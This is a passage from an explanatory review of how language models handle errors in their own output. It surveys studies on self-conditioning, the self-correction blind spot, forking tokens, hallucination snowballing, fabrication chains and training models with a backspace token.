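An early error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this with a task in which every step is easy. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total without writing out its reasoning. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the score counts only new errors.

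Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would take 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to context length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

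Larger models handled longer histories better but were no better at handling errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they lost accuracy as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. If the history consists of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum, and larger models are better at finding it.

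Self-conditioning makes the outlook worse than in the exponential argument, because each error raises the error rate for the steps that follow.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests the effect of mistakes in earlier assistant turns and of errors by the user. Averaged over subject areas, performance fell by 10% to 62%, depending on the model, and more planted mistakes did more damage. The researchers picked the mistakes at random from the available answers, so a model can follow an answer that it would have been unlikely to choose. Because the mistakes were planted, the experiment doesn't show that errors are more harmful when they are the model's own. Models also became more confident (their entropy fell) after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey had found the opposite one step after a surprising token. Any uncertainty that a bad token causes may therefore be gone by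 the time the error is established in the context.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a model carried forward an improbable error planted in its own output. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one. It never miscounted in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting on from the false number 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message included a reminder of the last correct number, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

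A model that had never miscounted in 8,000 steps would almost certainly have given the false number a very low probability. Yet once the number was in the text, the model continued counting from it, correctly adding one each time. Under the scoring used by Sinha and colleagues, all of these later steps would count as correct. An error can thus persist without causing new ones, whereas self-conditioning adds further errors. Serval tested only one small model on this point, and always took its most probable token.

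#### Attempts to prevent self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues had ordinary models write out their reasoning in each turn, but the effect remained. It also remained when they told models to recheck the previous total before each addition. Rechecking at first helped Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning, but the checks soon filled the context window. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing from the instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

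Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This suits a running total, because the model needs nothing earlier than the last total, but many tasks depend on earlier information. Leaving out earlier output also helps when models repair programs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that when small code models saw their own failed program, 33–68% of their new attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Fresh attempts also solved more problems. Removing errors from the record may not be enough for a model that acts on an outside system, as the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) suggests.

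Turning on thinking mode in the Qwen3 models had the largest effect. With it on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the context in the most likely way, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns. In the thinking the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. If that is typical, the models avoided the errors without having to detect them.

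This would explain why thinking doesn't help in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that reasoning models given wrong drafts of a solution tend to make errors structurally similar to those in the drafts, even when told the drafts are wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning the context reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Errors can also reinforce themselves within a single chain of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that become more confident each time they repeat the same text, and suggests that this could be a form of self-conditioning. Thinking seems to protect a model less reliably from text it is building on than from old answers it can ignore.

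Signs of self-conditioning also appear outside such artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues went through annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. They caution that the correctness of a step in agent tasks is often a matter of opinion.

### The same error from the model and from the user

Self-Correction Bench tests whether correction depends on who appears to have made the error. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the planted sentence *The answer is 3* appears either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it but doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text.

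Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

He tested 14 open models that had no special training for long reasoning. He used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 maths solutions with genuine errors by a language model. The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models reached the right answer only about 36% as often when the error was in their own turn.

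Appending the word *Wait* to the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives accuracy after an error in the model's own turn, averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column is for either a version of the model trained to reason at length or the same model in thinking mode.

| Model | Without *Wait* | With *Wait* | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
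| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

*Wait* contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to find it. But every original answer in this test was wrong, so the results can't show how often an unnecessary *Wait* would spoil a correct one. In Theron's experiments, inserted doubt also lowered accuracy after correct steps, which suggests that *Wait* would spoil some correct answers.

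Adding *Wait* helps less in models that often write it unprompted. Von Recum and colleagues found that on logic problems it raised robustness after a wrong step by less than one percentage point, though robustness had little room to improve. Yang and colleagues ended their planted thoughts with *But wait, let me think again*. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the planted thought was a wrong solution or a full-length thought about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its level without a planted thought.

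The blind spot may depend less on who wrote the error than its name suggests. *The answer is 3* is a complete answer, so a model would normally end its turn there. When the same words come from the user, the model has to start a new turn, in which it can comment on them. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of position in the conversation.

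He did find an internal counterpart of the combined difference in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, he subtracted the average hidden state after errors in user messages from the average after the same errors in the model's turn. Steering against this difference at the last token of the error made the models correct themselves more often, while steering along a random direction generally had little effect. Appending *Wait* hardly moved the hidden states along this difference, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

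Presenting errors as the user's helped much less when models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors when they were presented this way. They may not have known the right answer for the rest, so the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook mistakes they could have corrected.

Planted errors may tell us more about recovery from unlucky tokens than a model's ordinary mistakes do. Ordinary mistakes include many that the model considered likely, such as *Sydney* as the capital of Australia, and it will probably accept those from a user too. Before an unlucky token, the model's distribution favoured something else, often the right word, so the model should more often be able to correct the error when something prompts it to check. Researchers could test this by computing the probability that a model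 gave to each planted error and checking whether recovery depends on it.

### Why reinforcement learning can teach correction

Published text contains few open corrections for a model to imitate, because authors have already removed their mistakes. Tsui found that such corrections are also rare in the answers developers use to fine-tune chat models. He counted words such as *Wait*, *But*, *No* and *Hmm*, and the median answer in the ordinary fine-tuning datasets contained none. In two large datasets of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, although those texts are also much longer.

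In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text. It samples many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in successful solutions relative to those in failed ones. Some of these solutions contain errors, including errors caused by sampling an improbable token.

Suppose that after a particular slip, the model writes *Wait* in 5% of its samples. It reaches the right answer in 40% of the samples with *Wait* and 4% of those without it. Among 1,000 samples with this slip, 50 contain *Wait*, and 20 of those succeed. Of the other 950, 38 succeed. *Wait* therefore appears in about a third of the successful samples but only 5% of all samples, and training makes it more likely after this slip. The method doesn't need anyone to write corrections or mark errors. Like DAgger, it trains the model on situations that the model's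 own outputs create, but it uses a check of the final answer instead of an expert.

The method works only if the model already corrects itself occasionally, because training can't reinforce a continuation that never occurs. It also rewards unnecessary checks, as long as the answer is right. This may be one reason most of the backtracking Cheng and colleagues observed corrected nothing.

Comparisons between finished models fit this account. Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that they corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors from the user. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studies failures in models' own reasoning instead of planted errors. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as chat models on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but chat models recovered more often on LogiQA2,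 which depends more on recognising patterns. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in their other training data and in how much they write.

Imitation can also teach correction if the texts contain it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning texts, and the blind spot on his three sets of problems fell from 83% to 9%, from 97% to 35% and from 89% to 21%. More than 98% of the texts were not about mathematics, so the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than particular solutions. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 samples of reasoning improved by a similar amount. The most important factor therefore seems to be training text that includes errors and their corrections, which some researchers have also tried in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce such text without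 people writing it.

Whether a model corrects planted errors can also depend on the format of the conversation. The Qwen3 models in the table use the same weights with thinking on or off, and their training included reinforcement learning. Even so, they left most of the planted errors uncorrected when thinking was off.

### When the correction comes

Reasoning models usually react to a planted error quickly, if they react at all. For several of the reasoning models that Tsui tested, a word such as *Wait* was the most frequent first token after an error in their own turn. von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify each of the 20 sentences after a change as expressing doubt or not. The share expressing doubt was 15.3% in undisturbed reasoning. It rose sharply just after a change, most of all after irrelevant or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.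 Doubt was only slightly more common in solutions that ended correctly, so it often did not lead to a repair.

These experiments could not detect an even earlier reaction, because the planted wrong step was complete and the model could first react at the start of the next step. But a sampler can draw a bad token in the middle of a sentence. The results don't show whether the model would break off there, finish the sentence first, or adapt the rest of the sentence to the bad token.

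Some corrections come much later. In one example from von Recum and colleagues, the planted text opened an essay on bias in machine learning, and the model went on to discuss facial recognition before writing that it had gone off track. Yang and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model reached the right answer after a short unrelated thought. In 16, it returned to the question during its reasoning. In 9, it returned only in the final response, where it worked through the question again. In the other 5, it was right by chance.

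Correction takes extra text. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more after a planted wrong step than in their original solutions. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step written by another model.

The style of the earlier text also affects whether a model expresses doubt. In one of their seven changes, von Recum and colleagues had another language model paraphrase all the reasoning up to the cut. The paraphrases were more assertive, expressing doubt in only 6.8% of sentences. The models continued in the same tone, with doubt in 7.6% of sentences, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the planted errors. Paraphrasing early in a solution also shortened four models' reasoning by about 60%. The models lost accuracy by following error-free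 text because it contained fewer of the doubts that lead to checking.

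## Observing free generation: forks, fabrications and chains of errors

Researchers have to study text that a model generated itself, rather than text with planted errors, to learn how often its output goes wrong at a single token and what it writes next when that happens. One way is to take a finished answer and, at each position, test what would have followed if the sampler had drawn a different token.

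### How much hangs on one token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks, which are positions where the distribution of final answers changes abruptly. They started with answers that GPT-3.5 had written by greedy decoding. At each position they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, put each in place of the original and sampled 30 continuations. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which together gave the outcome distribution at that position, and then used a statistical test to find the forks. Each question took about a million tokens, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Zur and colleagues later used this method, called Forking Paths Analysis, in their steering experiments.

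In one example, the question concerned an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the answer, the most common outcome was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. Token 34 was *Mia*, and from there nearly every continuation ended with the name Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The answer went on to credit her with a film she had not appeared in. Replacing *Mia* with *Robin* completely changed the outcomes.

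The frequency of forks varied widely by task. The test found at least one fork in 63% of answers that required joining the last letters of four names, in 43% on a broad knowledge test, and in 27% to 32% on two sets of maths problems and one of multi-step factual questions. It found them in 7% of short stories and in none of the answers about whether a flipped coin was still heads up. Many forks occurred where the answer first appeared, but some were at tokens that looked harmless. In a problem about electricity costs, the most common final answer was wrong in both branches: $3,528 after an opening bracket and $504 after another token.

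Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a sampled answer would avoid every fork. If hₜ is the total probability, at position t, of tokens that would greatly change the outcome distribution, this chance is the product of 1 − hₜ over all positions. (The paper prints a different formula, but only this one fits its description.) The chance averaged 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These figures may be too low because the analysis weights each sampled continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations are already sampled more often. A few continuations can therefore dominate an estimate, so some apparent forks may be noise.

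The researchers found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the likelihood that it was a fork. If anything, probable tokens were slightly more likely to be forks. In a physics problem, the text forked at the first digit of the result, where GPT-3.5 gave 54% to the wrong digit, *9*, and 29% to the right one, *8*. Greedy decoding made this error certain, whereas sampling at temperature 1 would have produced the right digit almost a third of the time.

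However, the analysis provides little evidence about very improbable tokens. The original answers contained only the most probable token at each step, and the 5% threshold excluded alternatives like *water* in the rainbow sentence. The analysis shows that a probable token can determine an answer, but not how often a token with a probability of one in a thousand does.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who says *Billy woke up in a hole* but meant *hotel* is unlikely to change the story to match, while a language model might. GPT-3.5 did something like this in a problem about a farmer who has 45 goats on one farm and sells 20 of them. It subtracted 90 instead of 20 and got −45, then wrote that there cannot be negative goats, so the farmer must have sold them all. GPT-3.5 responded to the impossible number by changing the story instead of checking the subtraction.

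### Snowballing from a first word

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with *Yes* or *No* more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. When the answer was wrong, they always went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677.

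The researchers extracted the false claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, for example whether the number was divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. They concluded that the models had made these claims because they were consistent with the first word of the answer, not because the models lacked knowledge. In the prime-number set, though, every proposed factor was wrong, so a general tendency to answer *no* would also have counted as recognition.

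The main experiments used greedy decoding, so sampling did not cause the wrong first words. Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't do enough computation in one step to solve such problems. If so, the first word is partly a guess, but it can still have a high probability. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 39.9%. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that preferred the other answer could score far below 50%.

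Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, including all those about senators. Snowballing still accompanied about 95% of the remaining errors. In one chain of reasoning, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two. It could then complete the list only with a false flight, so it listed the two real ones and invented a third. It correctly rejected the invented flight when asked about it separately.

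Models that reason before answering are less vulnerable to a wrong first word, but they can still make an error later and build on it. Sinha and colleagues measured this effect, called self-conditioning, in recent models, but they used errors they had planted rather than ones the models made themselves.

### Chains of fabrications in newer models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines chains of errors that newer models produced unaided. Chakrabarti had models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families write long factual answers with thinking mode off. The default setting was temperature 1 without truncation, so the texts could include improbable tokens that arose naturally from sampling. Claude split each text into individual claims, searched the web for evidence and labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti calls an unsupported claim a fabrication.

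He then compared each model's next-token distribution with that of a stronger model, usually a larger one from the same family. For a candidate token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

where p is the probability from the model that wrote the text and q the probability from the stronger model. The mean of δ, weighted by p, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Chakrabarti calls this mean the bias and the variance of δ the risk. The mean of δ² is the square of the bias plus the risk.

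The table works out these quantities for steps with only two possible tokens, A and B. The probabilities are invented.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Stronger model's probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Mean disagreement (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 99%, 1% | 99.999%, 0.001% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
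| 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 0.06 | 4.50 | 0.91 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish a choice between two good tokens from a choice where the stronger model rejects one of them. It also doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

#### What happens around a fabrication

Chakrabarti lined up the texts at the first token of the first unsupported claim. Entropy and disagreement all peaked there and then fell back at different speeds. These are the values for Qwen3-8B, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the reference:

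| | Before the claim | At its first token | Level it settles at | Tokens to lose half the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Mean disagreement | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

In all four models he tested, entropy fell halfway back to its earlier level within one token, while the two measures of disagreement took about three to five tokens to do the same. He infers that the model soon becomes confident again but remains in a risky position.

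The peak in entropy occurs in the distribution from which the sampler drew the false token, so it reflects an open choice before the draw, not a reaction to the token. Entropy would also be expected to fall rapidly if the claim starts with a name, since the first part of a name largely determines the rest. True claims may show the same pattern, but the half-lives come only from unsupported claims.

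The contrast between confidence and risk also fades after roughly ten tokens. Once the curves had settled, the standard deviation for Qwen3-8B was 9% above its earlier level and entropy was 11% above. In the three smaller models, too, entropy stayed proportionally further above its earlier level than the standard deviation did. The contrast was also smaller when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different family, as the reference. The average half-life was then 1.5 tokens for the standard deviation and 0.4 for entropy.

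#### One fabrication after another

He also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. To exclude topics that a model knew nothing about, he used only texts that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Model | Next claim unsupported after a supported one | Same, after an unsupported one | Relative risk | Difference (points) |
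|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

Chakrabarti claims that larger models snowball faster because the relative risk rises with model size. But the difference in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The relative risk grows mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. In the smallest model, it couldn't have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of claims after a supported one were already unsupported.

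Larger models were also more accurate overall, despite the paper's opening statement that they are less reliable. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy over the course of a text than Qwen3-0.6B but remained far more accurate. Its estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to roughly 28% at the end, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%.

The relative risk can exceed 1 even if no fabrication causes the next, because some topics are harder than others. Suppose every text has eight claims and earlier claims have no influence on later ones. In half the texts, each claim has a 15% chance of being unsupported. In the other half, which cover harder topics, the chance is 65%. If we count only mixed texts, as Chakrabarti did, the relative risk is still about 1.4. The variation between texts in this example is about as large as in his statistical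 fit for Qwen3-8B. Differences in topic difficulty could therefore explain a good part of the 1.71, though not necessarily all.

Unlucky draws can't be the whole explanation either, because chains of fabrications also occur under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When Chakrabarti repeated the measurement this way on 32 prompts, the relative risk was between 1.43 and 2.14 for the five models tested. At the start of Qwen3-8B's first false claims, the entropy was 1.39 nats, so the average surprisal was that of a token with a probability of about 25%. The first tokens of false claims may be less likely than average, but these figures don't imply that they are improbable.

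#### Changing the draw

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti intervened while the models wrote. The stronger model computed its own distribution at each step. Whenever the writing model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's first choice, a program adjusted its distribution for two tokens. The program made tokens with an extreme δ less likely while keeping the mean of δ the same, to reduce the risk without reducing the bias.

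In the rest of the text, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The texts stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the share did not fall simply because the models wrote less. In the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, adjusting in the opposite direction had little effect or made the results worse, so changing the continuation alone can't explain the improvement. The intervention affected only about 16 to 48 tokens in a text of about 256.

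This is good evidence that the tokens sampled at a few positions affect many later claims. The size of the effect is less certain, because Chakrabarti reported the best of twelve settings per model and had only about twenty texts for each Qwen3 and OLMo-3 model. He calls the result an upper limit, because a user who could run the stronger model at every step could let it write the answer instead.

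He also applied the adjustment only to the text between two consecutive fabrications, which prevented the second one in 21% to 60% of cases. But he had chosen these cases because the second claim was unsupported, so redrawing the text without any adjustment would also have produced some supported claims. For Qwen3-8B, the adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of second fabrications, but half of the model's claims following an unsupported one were supported anyway. A better control would redraw the same text from the unmodified distribution.

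### Is the danger invisible to the model?

Chakrabarti concludes that this kind of failure is "invisible to the model itself", because the variance of δ depends on the stronger model's probabilities and so can't be calculated from the writing model's own distribution. The mathematics is correct, but the same is true of any quantity that refers to something outside the model, including whether a claim is true. A signal can still warn of an error without determining it exactly.

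The model's own distribution does contain part of the information. With two candidates, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same token, the risk is

p(1 − p) × (ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)])²

The first factor, p(1 − p), depends only on the writing model. As p approaches 0 or 1, this factor approaches zero, and so does the risk. A model that assigns probability 1 to a falsehood therefore has bias but no risk in this sense.

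This also clarifies what Chakrabarti calls the precarious state, in which entropy and mean disagreement are low but risk is high. If the first two are close to zero, both models assign a high probability to the same token. Nearly all the risk must then come from improbable tokens to which the stronger model assigns a far lower probability still, as in the third row of the table of invented probabilities. In that extreme case, the precarious state measures exposure to unlucky draws.

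For Qwen3-14B, he found that 40% of the tokens between two fabrications were precarious, compared with 23% of those between a fabrication and a supported claim. The shares were 44% and 38% for Qwen3-8B, and the difference was slightly reversed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The analysis doesn't show whether the sampler drew an improbable token in these stretches. Sorting the fabrications by the surprisal of their first tokens would help answer that.

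The direct test of invisibility used semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt disagree in meaning. For each unsupported claim, a program checked whether 25 other answers supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The score was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that followed another fabrication than for the first in a chain. But if none of the other answers mentions the claim, all 25 fall into the same category and the score is zero. A detail that arose from an earlier error will seldom appear in answers without that error, so its score may be low because the other answers don't mention it rather than because the model is confident.

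Output probabilities are also only a small part of what a model computes. Orgad and colleagues, cited in Chakrabarti's review of earlier work, found that internal states can encode the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Zur and colleagues could predict the likely outcome of a solution from hidden states. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims when asked about them in a new session, so the knowledge was available to the model but had no effect while it was justifying its answer. Chakrabarti asks whether a probe could find a signal of the risk he measures, which is still an open question.

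Another weakness in the argument is its reliance on the stronger model, because disagreement with that model isn't the same as error. Using disagreement alone, Chakrabarti could separate tokens in supported claims from those in unsupported claims with an AUROC of about 0.7. The study is also a single-author preprint, and no person checked Claude's labels. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, soon after a false claim, next-token entropy is a poor warning that another may follow.

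### Detection without repair

Models point out some errors in their own text but still can't correct them. A well-known example is the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. In 2025 users found that asking for it could send ChatGPT and other models into long sequences of failed attempts, which Futurism called "stammering" in ChatGPT's case. In one transcript, Claude 4 printed a unicorn, wrote that it was a unicorn, wrote that the real seahorse would follow, and printed an octopus. It then wrote, correctly, that there was probably no such emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it tried again and printed a wave and a seal.

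The error starts with the false belief, shared by many people, that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who suggests that models either learned the belief from people or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of what happens next. To write a word, a model has to build a hidden state in its last layer that resembles the output vector for that word's token. The output layer compares this hidden state with every token's vector and gives the closest matches the highest scores. For the seahorse, the model combines something like *seahorse* with something like *emoji*, which works for animals that have an emoji. No token matches this combination, so the highest score goes to a similar emoji, such as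 a horse or a tropical fish.

On this account, a wrong emoji can be the most probable token, so greedy decoding would print one too, and sampling noise isn't the cause. The printed emoji becomes input at the next position, and the text now contains the mismatch with the announced seahorse. Any reader could see it there, so *Wait, that's a unicorn* isn't evidence that the model compares the emoji with a stored intention. Lindsey's experiments do suggest such a comparison for single words.

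Each new attempt fails because the model still treats the emoji as real and its vocabulary still has no token for it. The model can recover only by giving up the belief that the emoji exists, which Claude 4 did until the user questioned it. Huang's account explains the first wrong emoji better than the repetition, and it comes from a post, not a controlled experiment.

Reasoning models can get stuck in a similar way without any missing token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme example in which GPT-OSS-20B tried to interpret a string of random characters.

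*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters working on a problem about divisibility by 22. The model reaches a contradiction, starts again, and repeats the same mistake and contradiction several times. It then writes *Wait, I'm stuck*, announces a new approach and writes the same sentence again, looping for about 19,000 tokens until it reaches the length limit. In another of this model's loops, the stronger model that had taught it could continue from just before the final loop and make progress, so recovery was still possible at that point, although the smaller model didn't manage it.

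Small models that operate software tools also repeat actions that have just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that telling them not to repeat a failed call did not reduce the repetition. Quoting the failed call made the models more likely to repeat it. Deleting the call restored the exact context that had produced it, so a model that always takes its most probable action will make the same call again.

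Deletion is more likely to work when the error was an unlucky draw. If the sampler draws *water* in the rainbow sentence, deleting it restores the earlier context, from which the sampler will draw *light* 98% of the time.

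## Training models to take a token back

Deleting an unlucky token is usually a good repair, but an ordinary language model can't do this because every output it can choose adds a token. Developers can give it a delete command by adding a token to the vocabulary and having the software that runs the model remove text whenever that token appears. The model must then learn when to use the command. Published text has no examples of its use, so researchers create them by inserting an error into correct text and following it with the command and the right continuation.

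Training on these examples might also teach a model to make mistakes and then delete them, because next-token training makes every token in the text more probable, including the planted errors. The usual precaution is to mask the errors, so that the model reads them but its predictions of them do not count toward the training loss.

### A backspace token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats text generation as a series of decisions. At each step, given the text so far, the model either appends a token or generates a backspace token, which removes the last one. The software also discards the removed token's entries in the key-value cache. This returns the model to exactly the state it was in before it sampled that token, with no record of the deletion.

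Deletion of this kind filters the sampler's output. Suppose the sampler draws token x with probability p(x), the model deletes it with probability d(x), and the sampler draws again after each deletion. The probability that x is the token that finally stays is

p(x)(1 − d(x)) / Σ p(y)(1 − d(y))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model always deletes *water* in the rainbow sentence and keeps everything else, *water* disappears from the output, and only one run in a thousand needs an extra draw. A probable mistake costs more. With *Sydney* at 90%, the model would have to delete it nine times on average before the sampler drew anything else.

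To counter exposure bias, SequenceMatch compares how often the model and human authors reach each pair of partial text and next action. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence between the human frequencies and an equal mixture of human and model frequencies. This divergence heavily penalises the model for producing texts that people don't write.

To minimise this divergence, Cundy and Ermon borrow a technique from imitation learning that looks for a reward function with high values on the expert's behaviour and low values on the learner's. The model's own logits supply the function. If ℓ(a|s) is the logit of action a after text s, and V(s) = ln Σ exp ℓ(a|s) is the value of that text, the logits imply the reward

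r(s, a) = ℓ(a|s) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the text after the action and γ is a discount factor below 1. Rearranging gives ℓ(a|s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), so an action's logit depends partly on the value of the text it leads to. After a token that no author would write, every further token leads to another text of low value, while the backspace leads back to one of high value.

In principle, the model can learn to delete its own bad draws because its training data includes text it has sampled. In practice, it also needed demonstrations, so Cundy and Ermon inserted a random token followed by a backspace, with a small probability at each position. They kept the correct token as the label at that position so that the model wasn't trained to produce the inserted one. A sampler's bad draws are similar, but they are often subtler than these inserted tokens, which are usually absurd because they are picked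 uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 arithmetic problems, such as subtraction in base 7. On 200 new problems, training with SequenceMatch produced more accurate answers than ordinary training, with or without planted errors. When the researchers began four solutions with random digits, the model deleted the incorrect digits each time. They count three of the four final answers as correct, but only two of the answers printed in the paper match the solutions.

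In the SequenceMatch experiments on web text, models sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, and their output was scored with MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones. Ordinary training scored 0.85 and SequenceMatch scored 0.91. Adding planted errors and the backspace token to ordinary training gave 0.84, so the ability to delete did not improve the text without the new loss. A method that penalises repetition reached 0.89, which is within the margin of error of SequenceMatch.

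Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of several news and blog passages with a random one, and the model usually deleted it at once. It kept the random token only in a report on a close election, which now ended *A recount is not automatic, operations*. The model continued with *manager Michael McLaughlin said*, making the stray word part of an invented official's job title. In a translation test, the model also deleted tokens it had generated itself. It wrote *Il call* in a French sentence, deleted *call* and continued with *rentrait*.

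### Regret, and pretraining on corrected steps

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked why a model that can find its mistakes afterwards doesn't correct them immediately. They trained models from scratch on program-generated school maths problems, so they could identify every wrong step. In one problem, the number of backpacks at Central High depends on how many film studios the school has and how many backpacks are in each. Each step of a solution begins by naming a quantity, as in *Define Central High's Backpack as*. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

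Just after the model names a quantity, a probe can read from its hidden state whether that quantity is ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the cases where the model had just named a quantity too early. Ye and colleagues call such a detected mistake "regret". They suggest that the model considers many quantities before it names one, and can check a single quantity more carefully once the name is in the text.

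The gap between 99% and 60% arises because a model tends to make mistakes where its internal estimate is wrong, so a probe that reads this estimate does worst on the mistakes it is needed to catch. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Part 2.1 of the same series, traces the mistakes mainly to wrong internal estimates of which quantities were ready or necessary. It concludes that many are systematic, not merely the result of random generation. Some were already detectable in the hidden states before the model wrote its first step.

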